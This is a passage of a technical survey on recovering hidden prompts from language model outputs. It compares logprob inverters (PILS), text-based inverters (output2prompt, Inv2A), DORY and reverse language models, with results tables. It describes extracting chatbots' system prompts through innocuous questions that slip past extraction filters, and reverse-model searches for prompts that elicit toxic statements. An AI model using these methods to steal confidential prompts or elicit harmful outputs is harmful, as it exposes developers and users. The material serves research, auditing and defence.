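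The method relies on the equation ℓ = *Wh*. Let *D* be the number of values in the hidden state *h*, and let *w*ᵢ be the row of *W* that belongs to token *i*. The logprob of that token is

log *p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* − log Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

The last term is the same for every token. Subtracting the logprob of a reference token *r* removes it:

log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ᵣ) = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵣ) · *h*

Each log-ratio is therefore a weighted sum of the *D* numbers in the hidden state *h*, so *D* log-ratios give *D* linear equations in *D* unknowns. If none of the equations follows from the others, they determine *h*, and *h* determines the probabilities of all the remaining tokens. The investigator needs only *D* + 1 logprobs, one for the reference token and one for each of *D* others.

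The smallest useful example is a model with three tokens, a hidden state of one number, *h* = 0.5, and weights of 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Weight | Logit | Probability | Log-ratio to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.506 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.0 | 0.186 | 0.0 |

Suppose the investigator sees only the probabilities of A and C. The log of 0.506/0.186 is 1.0, which must equal 2*h*, so *h* is 0.5. The log-ratio of B to C must then be 0.5, which makes B about 1.65 times as probable as C, or 0.307. The investigator would therefore learn nothing new by looking up B's probability. On a graph with one axis for each token's logit, every output this model can produce lies on a single straight line.

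Solving for *h* requires the weights, which commercial developers keep secret. PILS avoids this by giving the log-ratios directly to the inverter. In the example, the inverter would receive the log-ratio 1.0. Because the log-ratio is always twice the hidden state, the inverter could learn how it relates to the prompt. With a real model, the inverter receives the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix, which stays fixed as long as the investigator uses the same tokens every time.

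Some tokens have such similar weights that their equations are nearly the same. Nazir and colleagues therefore use *D* + 100 randomly chosen tokens. For Llama 2 7B, where *D* is 4,096, that is about 4,200 numbers per step instead of 32,000.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, PILS is estimated to need about 4,600 values per step, while logit-to-text needs 100,277. PILS could therefore use 21 steps of output and still need fewer values than logit-to-text needs for one. The 4,600 figure is based on work by Finlayson and colleagues, but they estimated the hidden state's size at 4,096, so the true saving may be slightly larger. Carlini and colleagues determined the exact size, and OpenAI confirmed it but asked them not to publish it.

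Restricting PILS to a single step tests whether the compression loses anything. On the base model, this version recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly, nearly the same as logit-to-text's 26.6%. On the chat model, it recovered 24.3%, compared with 17.0% for standard logit-to-text. Nazir and colleagues suggest that log-ratios are easier for the inverter to use because they are a linear function of the hidden state.

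### What later steps reveal

PILS turns the log-ratios from each output step into one input vector for T5's encoder, so 16 steps become a sequence of 16 vectors. Using more steps helps partly because base models often repeat a prompt word for word and chat models tend to paraphrase it.

*Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), a blog post about PILS, gives the example prompt "Tell me about a time you felt afraid". Llama 2 Chat replied that it was just an AI without personal experiences or emotions, "including fear". PILS recovered most of the prompt from the first few steps, but it recovered "afraid" only when the model wrote "fear", and "felt" only when it wrote "have". A word in the reply can therefore help recover a prompt word that it doesn't resemble.

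An inverter also improves when given more steps than it was trained on. One trained on 16 steps exactly recovered 23.4% of the coding instructions from 16 steps of Llama 2 Chat's output, and 56.7% from 32 steps. Nazir and colleagues think T5's design explains this, because T5 uses the distance between positions in a sequence and has no weights tied to particular positions. T5 had also processed longer sequences in its original training on text. It can therefore process steps beyond the sixteenth, which may contain information about parts of the prompt that the first 16 did not reveal.

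Additional steps of output help less as the output gets longer, and they do not help an inverter trained on only one step. Training on more steps still helps. An inverter trained on 32 steps recovered 59.6% of the coding instructions from 32 steps of output.

### How much PILS recovers

The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly. The PILS inverter was trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 for Llama 2 Chat, and trained on 16 and tested on 32 for the other two models. Output2prompt is an inverter that uses only text.

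| Target model | Method | Held-out instructions | Coding instructions | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Logit-to-text, tuned variant | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Output2prompt | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | PILS | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Best request for the prompt | 36.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | PILS | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | PILS | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

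On Llama 2 Chat, PILS more than doubled the best earlier exact recovery rate for held-out instructions and raised the rate for coding instructions from 17% to 60%. The inverter had not trained on that collection of coding instructions, so it did not simply memorize them. Coding requests are probably easier to recover because answers restate them in detail. For instance, the answer to a request for a Python script to find the average of numbers in an array began by introducing a script that does that. PILS recovered only 13% of the Anthropic HH prompts exactly. Some of these are requests for something harmful, and a standard refusal repeats little of the request.

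PILS did not make asking obsolete. On the base model, the best request still beat it on both sets of unfamiliar prompts.

Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. With the same 16 training steps and 32 test steps, PILS recovered 45.4% of held-out instructions from Llama 2 Chat and 32.6% from Llama 3 Instruct. For coding instructions, the figures were 56.7% and 21.6%. Nazir and colleagues suspect the cause is Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and instruction-following. However, they trained the Llama 3 inverter for only 50 passes through the data, compared with 100 for Llama 2, which may account for some of the difference.

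System prompts were even harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues ran Llama 2 Chat with system prompts from two public collections, asked it "Who are you?" and gave PILS 64 steps of the answer. One collection, Awesome, contains prompts written for ChatGPT. The other contains prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customized chatbots.

| PILS on system prompts | Awesome: token F1 | GPT Store: token F1 |
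|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 38.3 | 34.1 |
| After training on 50 examples from the collection | 50.7 | 43.7 |

For comparison, token F1 on the held-out instructions was 88.9. Without extra training, BLEU was only 7.7 for Awesome and 10.8 for the GPT Store, so PILS recovered some words but few phrases. The GPT Store figures after extra training are especially uncertain because only 29 prompts were left for testing.

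Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that discourages models from revealing their system prompts. Another likely reason is that system prompts are long and cover many things. Ye and colleagues found that such prompts caused problems for every inverter they tested, and logit-to-text recovered none of their 500 system prompts exactly. An answer to "Who are you?" is also unlikely to reflect most of a developer's instructions. A question about a forbidden subject might reveal more, but the experiment used only "Who are you?"

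### Why a better inverter can transfer worse

Training a PILS inverter takes about a week on four professional graphics cards, and also requires running the target model on two million prompts. So an attacker would rather train one on an open model and use it on other models.

A logit-to-text inverter trained on one model can be used on another only if the two have the same vocabulary, and it loses much of its accuracy on the new model. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat had a token F1 of 75.8 on that model, but only 43.6 on the 13-billion version and 43.1 on the 70-billion version.

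Nazir and colleagues extended transfer to models with different vocabularies. Mistral 7B, for example, shares about 24,000 tokens with Llama 2. They use least squares, the method often used to fit a line through scattered points, to find the Llama hidden state that would come closest to producing Mistral's logprobs for the shared tokens. They then compute the log-ratios that Llama would produce from that hidden state and give them to the inverter.

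The results were poor. On held-out instructions, PILS reached a token F1 of 37.7 for Mistral, while output2prompt reached 61.0 from text alone. PILS also trailed on the coding instructions (43.1 against 69.9) and on Anthropic HH (19.1 against 35.9). Even on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has the same vocabulary as the model PILS trained on, it reached only 47.4, so differences in vocabulary can't be the main problem.

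Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns features specific to its target model. Because training barely constrains the probabilities of unlikely tokens, two models can both give "Paris" the highest probability and still rank thousands of unlikely tokens differently. An inverter that learns one model's pattern does better on that model but worse on any other.

The least-squares step probably also loses information. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the set of outputs a model can produce is distinctive enough to identify it. Mistral's logprobs will therefore generally not fit any Llama hidden state exactly, and the calculation discards whatever doesn't fit. Output2prompt avoids both problems because it is not given the probabilities of unlikely tokens. It has to learn from the wording of answers, and different models often answer the same question in similar words.

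## How much of a prompt can be recovered from text alone?

In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on text samples but gave it only one answer to each prompt, and it recovered no prompts exactly. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov gave an inverter 64 answers to each prompt, and it recovered 21% of the prompts exactly.

### Many answers to one prompt

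The output2prompt method relies on the randomness of sampling. The target model words each answer differently, so one answer may reflect a part of the prompt that another leaves out. In one example, the hidden prompt was a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. All three sample answers named coal, but only one mentioned "the options given". Another called coal option D, although the prompt had only three options. An inverter given several answers is more likely to use the good clue and ignore the bad one.

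Output2prompt is a T5 model, like logit-to-text. T5's encoder normally compares every token with every other token, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Sixteen answers of 64 tokens make 1,024 tokens, or about a million pairs. Zhang and colleagues encode each answer separately, which leaves 16 × 64² = 65,536 pairs, a sixteenth as many. The decoder then takes all the encoded answers together and generates one prompt. With 16 answers, encoding them separately cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes, but it also lowered the share of prompts recovered exactly from 25.0% to 21.1%.

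Output2prompt trained on 30,000 prompts, compared with over two million for logit-to-text, and training took four hours on one graphics card. Each training prompt needs 64 answers, or 1.92 million in total, so the saving is smaller than the difference in prompt counts. On the base model, Llama 2 7B, output2prompt recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for logit-to-text.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen answers. With 32 answers, output2prompt already had a higher BLEU than logit-to-text, and going from 64 to 256 answers raised its BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. The answers also have to differ from one another. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0.

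It is hard to get 64 answers to the same user prompt, because someone who finds a single published answer can't generate 63 more without already having the prompt. Output2prompt also did badly on ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, and on Unnatural Instructions, a collection of prompts written by a language model. Exact matches were close to zero, and BLEU was 2.5 and 4.4, even though the training set was drawn from a larger collection that includes prompts from both sources.

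### Asking a chatbot about itself

System prompts suit the method better, because an attacker can ask the same chatbot as many questions as they like. Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they had GPT-3.5 write one for each of 26,000 real chatbots, based on the chatbot's name and description. They trained an inverter on 25,000 of these. To collect the 64 outputs, they asked each chatbot for 16 sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask, 16 situations in which it would be useful and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. These are ordinary requests, so a filter that blocks attempts to extract the prompt would probably not stop them.

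The table shows the results without extra training. In the last column, GPT-4o judged whether the original and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

| Test prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged likely to produce similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Awesome | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |
| GPT Store | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |

The test in the first row favors the inverter because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test prompts, in the same promotional style and with the same opening words. The inverter kept to that style even when the original prompt was quite different. When tested on a system prompt for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, it recovered the product's name and purpose but also described it as trained on a "vast amount of code repositories", which the original doesn't mention. It left out the instructions to turn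 away unrelated questions and to plan in pseudocode before writing code.

A chatbot's description of itself is unlikely to cover such rules, and some instructions may have no effect on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a history expert but to become a technology forecaster when the user enters "CHANGE". An attacker who didn't enter that keyword would recover only the history expert instructions.

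Output2prompt transfers to other models better than inverters that use probabilities, but it still loses some accuracy. The inverter trained on GPT-3.5's answers had a token F1 of 74.7 on that model, 74.5 on Mixtral 8x22B, 61.1 on GPT-4 and 52.6 on Qwen 1.5 110B. For user prompts, an inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat recovered 9.0% exactly from GPT-3.5 and 6.1% from Google's Gemma 2B, less than half its rate on Llama 2 Chat.

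### Guessing without a trained inverter

An investigator can also show a general-purpose model a few answers with their prompts and ask it to guess the prompt behind a new answer. Two methods improve on these guesses without training.

*DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model's uncertainty about each output token to recover the prompt. A token's uncertainty is its logprob without the minus sign, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 has an uncertainty of about 2.3. In tests on three models, output tokens that also occurred in the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty than those that did not. This makes sense because a model that is restating its prompt assigns a high probability to the next word.

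DORY turns this into a procedure. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with an answer that contains a Python function:

1. The model guesses a draft from the answer: "Provide a Python function to find the biggest number in a list."
2. DORY picks out the answer's key sentence and keeps the tokens whose uncertainty is below the average for the whole answer. These are the hint: "function", "largest" and "number".
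3. It runs the draft through the target model and extracts a second hint from the new answer. A word that appears only in the second hint, here "biggest", is probably a mistake in the draft.
4. The model revises the draft with the help of the hint and the suspected mistake: "Write a function that finds the largest number in a list."

With GPT-3.5 as the target, DORY raised BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches, from 28.4 to 43.2 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. But ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the two prompts share in order, fell from 48.1 to 47.7. DORY probably removed wrong words from the guesses without getting much more of the original sentence right. It helped more with mathematics questions, where BLEU-1 rose from 23.9 to 49.2 and ROUGE-L from 53.5 to 60.0.

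DORY is most useful to someone without training data. On Alpaca prompts to Llama 2 Chat, an inverter that used probabilities needed at least 40,000 training prompts to match DORY. With far more data, a trained inverter can do much better. Nazir and colleagues report a BLEU of 80.5 on Alpaca for PILS, which was trained on other prompts from the same collection, compared with 22.6 for DORY. DORY also needs the probability of each output token, which many services no longer return, so it is not strictly a text-only method.

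In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) try to recover prompts using only the text of the answers. They first had GPT-3.5 guess a prompt from one answer, a list of business ideas. Its guess mentioned customer service and data analytics, which were in the answer but not in the prompt. When given five answers to the same prompt, GPT-3.5 left these details out.

They then added a search modelled on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidates and keeps the best. GPT-3.5 writes five candidate prompts, and the search runs each one through the target model. It measures the word overlap between the candidate's answer and each of the five original answers, then scores the candidate by averaging the mean overlap and the highest overlap. For example, overlaps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.4, so the score is 0.6. The highest overlap gets extra weight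 because even a good candidate may produce an answer that resembles only one of the originals. GPT-3.5 then lists how each candidate's answer differs from the originals and revises the candidate to reduce those differences. Better revisions replace weaker candidates, and the search stops after five rounds.

This takes 230 queries per prompt. Training and using output2prompt would take fewer queries in total only for someone who wanted to recover more than 11,000 prompts.

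The search favors prompts that reproduce the observed answers, so it may return one quite unlike the original. In one test, the hidden system prompt asked the model to use keyboard characters to draw any object the user named, without explanation. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, and the search returned a prompt asking for a drawing of a cat. That prompt would reproduce the answers, but it wouldn't work for other objects.

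### One answer and the target model's weights

Ye and colleagues developed Inv2A, which uses the target model to write the prompt. It can work from a single answer but needs the model's weights. The idea is that the model already links prompts to answers in its latent space (the vectors it computes internally), so an inverter doesn't have to learn that link from scratch.

This rests on two assumptions. Source invariance means that different answers to the same prompt share a meaning, which the latent space should represent consistently. Cyclic invariance means that if a latent space can take the model from a prompt to an answer, it can also take the model from the answer back to the prompt.

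Going back is not as simple as feeding the answer into the model. When Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, BLEU was only 4.75. Inv2A therefore adds an encoder, taken from T5, which turns the answer into a sequence of vectors. The target model receives these vectors together with its usual embeddings of the answer's words, and writes the prompt. Only the encoder and the layer that connects it to the target model change during training, which has two stages:

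1. **Alignment.** The encoder learns to produce similar vectors for answers to the same prompt and different vectors for answers to different prompts. For two answers to the same prompt with similarity *s*⁺, the loss is −log[exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)]. The sum covers all the answers in the comparison, and the constant *τ* controls how sharply the loss separates them.
2. **Reinforcement.** The encoder learns from pairs of answers and prompts to produce vectors that lead the target model to write the right prompt. The first 20% of the data trains only the connecting layer, and the rest trains both parts.

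Ye and colleagues tested inversion on Llama 2 Chat. They tried to recover each user prompt from one answer and each system prompt from eight answers. The user prompts came from eight collections, and the system prompts came from the collection that GPT-3.5 wrote.

| Method | User prompts: exact match | User prompts: BLEU | System prompts: exact match | System prompts: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
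| GPT-4o, given four examples | 4.3% | 26.8 | 0% | 11.0 |
| Output2prompt | 4.0% | 35.3 | 0% | 21.3 |
| Inv2A | 10.4% | 41.8 | 0.4% | 24.3 |

So the 2023 text inverter's failure could be overcome, even with only one answer. But the test may have been easier than ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the target model on each collection to make its answers follow the prompts more closely. Output2prompt's BLEU also varied widely between collections, from 17.6 on Self-Instruct, whose prompts often specify an answer format, to 82.6 on mathematics questions.

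Ye and colleagues report an average gain of 4.77 BLEU points (written as 4.77%) over nine datasets. This matches the average of two gains over output2prompt, 6.44 points for user prompts and 3.09 for system prompts, so the one system prompt dataset counts as much as the other eight together. If each dataset counted equally, the average gain would be about 6.1 points.

The results only partly support the theory behind the method. When Ye and colleagues had Qwen2 write the prompts in place of the target model, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4. Inv2A's advantage therefore seems to come more from having a capable language model write the prompt than from that model being the target. Leaving out the alignment stage lowered BLEU by 1.3 points.

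### Wording, meaning and function

"Recovered" means different things in these studies. The exact match rates in the table come from different test prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs to recover a user prompt | Main measure of success | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output2prompt | 64 answers | Similar meaning | 21.1% |
| DORY | One answer and its token probabilities | Shared wording | Not reported |
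| Reverse prompt engineering | Five answers | Similar meaning | Not reported |
| Inv2A | One answer and the model's weights | Shared wording and similar meaning | 10.4% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need the exact prompt to copy a chatbot, since one with the same overall meaning would work as well. They measure meaning by embedding similarity, which is a weak test. Their system prompt inverter writes about 200 tokens however long the original is, so it must have left out a good deal of the originals that averaged 433 tokens. Similarity for those was still 97.4 out of 100, compared with 97.8 for originals of about 200 tokens. The score also depends on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan's recovered prompts scored 90.1 with one OpenAI model and 71.2 with another.

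GPT-4o's judgements come closer to testing whether a recovered prompt works like the original, but GPT-4o only read the prompts, without running them. Zhang and colleagues say output2prompt succeeds over 75% of the time on new collections by this measure, but only two of their eight scores for such collections are that high.

Li and Klabjan tested more directly whether inferred prompts work. They inferred prompts from marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics, then used those prompts to generate new texts of the same kind. In a blind comparison, people preferred these to texts generated from standard templates in 66 of 84 votes. This shows that the inferred prompts were useful, but not that they were similar to the originals.

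One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows that a high similarity score can hide a serious omission. The original system prompt tells the model to act as a talent coach for job interviews. The user gives a job title, and the model suggests what a curriculum should include and what questions a candidate should be able to answer. After extra training on similar prompts, output2prompt recovered the coach and the questions but lost the curriculum, and the similarity score was still 94.6. GPT-4o judged that the two prompts would not produce similar outputs, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to noise in its judgements. Those judgements were inconsistent, since GPT-4o had accepted an earlier version, with a similarity of 85.7, that also lacked the curriculum.

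To compare the prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked for a frontend engineer's curriculum and two questions, and all versions produced similar answers. But their request stated the task that was missing from the recovered prompt, so the model would probably have answered much the same with no system prompt. If a user typed only "frontend engineer", as the original prompt expects, the model would have no instruction to suggest a curriculum under the recovered version.

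## What can a language model that reads right to left do?

The inverters described so far learned from prompts paired with a model's answers or internal numbers. A reverse language model, which predicts each token from the tokens after it, can learn from almost any text, because most passages follow other text. It can then start from an answer and write backward to a possible question.

### One sentence in both directions

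By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text *x* with *T* tokens is a product of one factor per token. The factors can run in either direction:

P(*x*) = ∏ P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) = ∏ P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₊₁, …, *x*_T)

Suppose that a language consists of four equally likely sentences: "Dogs chase cats", "Dogs chase cars", "Dogs bury bones" and "Owls hunt mice". If each word is one token, the probability of the first sentence is

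- forward: P(Dogs) × P(chase | Dogs) × P(cats | Dogs chase) = 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4
- backward: P(cats) × P(chase | cats) × P(Dogs | chase cats) = 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4

The product of the word probabilities is the same in both directions, but the uncertainty falls on different words. In forward order, every word is uncertain, whereas in backward order, "cats" determines all the words that remain.

Training a reverse model requires no new architecture. The developer tokenizes the text as usual, reverses the order of the tokens and trains an ordinary language model on the result. Suhail and colleagues point out that tokenizing has to come before the reversal. Reversing the letters first would turn "cats" into "stac", which the tokenizer might split into quite different pieces.

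An investigator can invert an answer by reversing its tokens, letting the model continue, and reversing the continuation to get a prompt. The probability that the model assigns to a whole prompt this way estimates P(prompt | answer), the posterior from Bayes' rule.

### Ordinary text and the target model

Whether this is the right posterior depends on the training text. A reverse model trained on ordinary text learns nothing about the target model, so its posterior can differ from the one that inversion requires:

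- reverse model: P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P_text(*y* | *x*) × P_text(*x*)
- inversion: P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P_target(*y* | *x*) × P_users(*x*)

The prompts a reverse model suggests for an output will match the prompts that actually lead the target model to it if the target continues text as people do and its users' prompts resemble ordinary text. A base model comes close to the first condition because it has learned to imitate human text, but a chat model does not. In novels and customer service logs, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" might follow a request for a refund, while a chat model often writes it after a request for something dangerous. A reverse model trained on novels and logs would suggest the refund request, which the chat model might answer instead of refusing.

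The difference matters most to auditors, who usually look for outputs that a model should not produce. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, ordinary text is little help in finding the question that led to the mistake.

One remedy is to train on data from the target, as Suhail and colleagues do and *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* does for its investigator models. Another is to let a reverse model propose prompts, then check them on the target.

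In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) pretrained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and used it to search for text that would lead Pythia-160m, a small base model, to produce chosen toxic statements. Their beam search extended several candidate prompts backward from the statement, one token at a time, and kept the most promising. The resulting prompts made the toxic statements more probable than did prompts found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses the target model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.

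The reverse model's prompts were also more likely than GCG's to elicit toxic responses from Llama 2. This is probably because different models learn from similar human text, so a natural lead-in to a toxic statement works on many of them, whereas GCG can exploit quirks of one model's weights. Reverse models can also provide good starting points for other searches. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, for example, begin their sampling from a question that a reverse model wrote.

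### Scoring an answer by its question

A reverse model can also judge how well an answer fits a question that the investigator already has. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, had Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 write 16 answers to each of 805 questions. A reverse model then picked the answer that made the question most probable. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with its own, with a correction for its preference for long ones:

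| Method of choosing an answer | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Taking a single answer | 24.4% |
| Forward model scores the answer, given the question | 24.3% |
| Gemini scores its own answers, given the question | 27.1% |
| Forward model scores the question, given the answer | 29.2% |
| Reverse model scores the question, given the answer | 32.4% |

The forward model in the fourth row read text in the usual order but was prompted to work from answer to question. It gained about five points over the forward model that scored answers. Training on reversed tokens added another three points.

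The direction of scoring mattered far more in a search for medical papers that answer a plain-English query. On a ranking measure that runs up to 100, scoring each paper given the query reached only 3.9. Scoring the query given each paper reached 43.2 with the reverse model and 48.1 with the instructed forward model. Bayes' rule explains why:

log P(paper | query) = log P(query | paper) + log P(paper) − log P(query)

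The middle term depends on how predictable the paper's language is, regardless of the query. For a long technical text, it can outweigh the term that measures relevance. So the main benefit here comes from scoring the query, which a forward model can also do.

Yerram and colleagues also used their reverse model as a safety check against harmful requests disguised to get past a filter. The model generates several questions that could have led to the answer, and the filter checks those instead of the original request. On two sets of harmful questions that the filter had missed entirely, this caught 73% of one (which had only 11 questions) and 35% of the other. It also blocked 2% of a set of easy, harmless questions. The method helps because the reverse model produces the plain question that people would normally write. Exact inversion would be useless here, since it would return the same disguised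 request that had already passed the filter.

### LEDOM, a large reverse model

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. About 284 billion came from general text, 102 billion from mathematics and 48 billion from code. For comparison, they trained forward models with the same design, tokenizer and data.

LEDOM can write a plausible question for a given answer. From a worked solution that multiplied three eggs a day by seven days, it produced a word problem about how many eggs Alyssa's cat eats in a week. The problem fits the solution, but the solution mentions neither Alyssa nor a cat, so someone trying to recover the original question would have no reason to trust those details.

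Yin and colleagues also report that LEDOM resolves the "reversal curse", the tendency of forward models that have learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A". Given "is the author of Harry Potter", LEDOM supplies J. K. Rowling. However, when a sentence names the author first, a model that reads backward reads the book before the author. The same reasoning suggests that LEDOM would have trouble starting from the name. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) addresses the problem by training one model in both directions, treating reversed text as a second language. This doubles the number of training tokens.

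On standard tests, the 7-billion-parameter LEDOM did worse than its forward counterpart, by widely varying margins:

| Test | Forward model | LEDOM |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 67.1% | 62.4% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 57.3% | 39.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.4% | 1.2% |

These tests are a poor guide to inversion. Yin and colleagues reversed the tokens within each question and answer but still gave LEDOM the question first, whereas the answer came first in its training data.

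They had more success using LEDOM to choose among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem. Their score combines both directions, with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

score = P_forward(solution | problem)^(1−*λ*) × P_reverse(problem | solution)^*λ*

The idea is that a condition in the problem is harder to recover from a solution that ignores it. After extra training on mathematics, LEDOM made choices that raised the accuracy of the model QwenMath from 78.0% to 80.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 16.7% (five correct answers) to 23.3% (seven). Yin and colleagues compared these choices with random ones and with the model's single greedy solution, but not with choices based on forward probability alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading backward.

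### Is backward prediction harder?

In theory, no. Both directions multiply out to the same probability, so two perfect models would have the same average loss, the negative logprob of the correct token. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested this on real models. They trained pairs that differed only in direction, using the same web text. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was:

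| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

In the largest English pair, the forward model's loss was 2.880 and the backward model's was 2.902, so the forward model gave the correct token about 2% more probability on a geometric average. The gap grew as the context length increased from 16 to 512 tokens, and in every language tested, larger models did better forward than backward. Building a new tokenizer from reversed text left the gap unchanged, so the tokenizer was not the cause.

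Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that some relationships are easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. To illustrate this, they trained models on strings containing two prime numbers and their product. Multiplying primes is easy, but finding large primes from their product is believed to be very hard. A perfect model would have a total loss of 17.64 in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model about 30. The backward model learned less than one bit about the larger prime from the product, but once it had that prime, it found the smaller one almost every time.

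Papadopoulos and colleagues extend the argument from products of primes to ordinary language. A simple rule for predicting later words from earlier ones usually has a more complicated inverse. People learn and pass on language in the forward direction, so languages may have evolved to keep the forward rules simple. The researchers found the expected pattern in artificial languages made of binary strings, but this does not show that the same mechanism causes the gap in English or French.

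Yin and colleagues' reverse models also had a higher loss. By the chain rule, the words before a token and the words after it are equally informative on average over a whole text, so the difference must come from how much a model of limited size learns from each side. Yin and colleagues' suggestion that the words before a token are more informative on average therefore cannot be right as stated.

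Other studies also found that the disadvantage is small or depends on the training. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), backward versions of GPT-2 predicted neuroscience papers less well than forward versions at three sizes, but did about equally well on a test of neuroscience knowledge. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on both directions handled them equally well, and that some texts were easier backward. When they instead continued training a forward model, its loss on reversed text stayed higher, probably because it had already seen so much forward text.

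An equal total does not make the two directions interchangeable. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) stresses that reversed text still has different statistics from ordinary text, since grammar and argument have a direction. Nor does it mean that recovering a prompt is as hard as predicting an answer. If H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, then

H(answer | prompt) − H(prompt | answer) = H(answer) − H(prompt)

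When answers are longer and more varied than prompts, as they often are, an ideal reader would be less uncertain about the prompt after seeing the answer than about the answer after seeing the prompt. A gap of 1% to 3% in average loss is therefore not a serious obstacle to inversion. Some prompts could still be practically impossible to recover, such as a request to multiply two large primes when the answer gives only the product.

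### PTP: a reverse model of one target

PTP, which stands for previous-token prediction, aims to reverse a particular target using only its text. Suhail and colleagues tested it mainly on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. **Sampling.** They give the target a single token and let it continue to 256 tokens. They do this for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which produces about 38 million tokens and takes an hour on one A100 graphics card.
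2. **Training.** They reverse these texts and train an inverse model on them. It has the same design as Qwen3-0.6B but starts from random weights. Every pass through the vocabulary uses newly sampled text.
3. **Fine-tuning.** They take 400 prompts from ShareGPT, have the target answer them, and train the inverse model on each prompt and answer, reversed as one sequence.
4. **Inversion.** The inverse model reads a new answer backward and continues into the prompt. Sampling several times gives several candidates.

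The target generated the sampled texts by itself, so they differ from what users type. It sampled each token from its five most probable, which leaves out many of the surprising words in real prompts. In terms of Bayes' rule, the inverse model learns about the target in the sampling stage, and fine-tuning then brings the inverse model's prior closer to real prompts.

The table gives the results on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, with one answer to each. The inverse model used for Llama 2 was the one built for Qwen.

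| Source of the answers | "Exact" | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base version | 35.1 | 40.6 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, chat version | 64.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 17 | 17 | 33 | 84 |

The "exact" column cannot be the share of prompts recovered perfectly, although Suhail and colleagues define it that way. A perfect recovery has a token F1 of 100, so average token F1 can never be lower than the exact match rate. But for the chat version of Qwen, token F1 is 63.6 and the "exact" score is 64.8. Their token F1 is also unusual, because output2prompt scores only 21.0 on it but 69.9 on ROUGE-L, and a prompt that shares a long sequence of words with the original must also share those words. Both measures probably compare the prompts position by position, so one extra word at the start can make all the words after it count as wrong.

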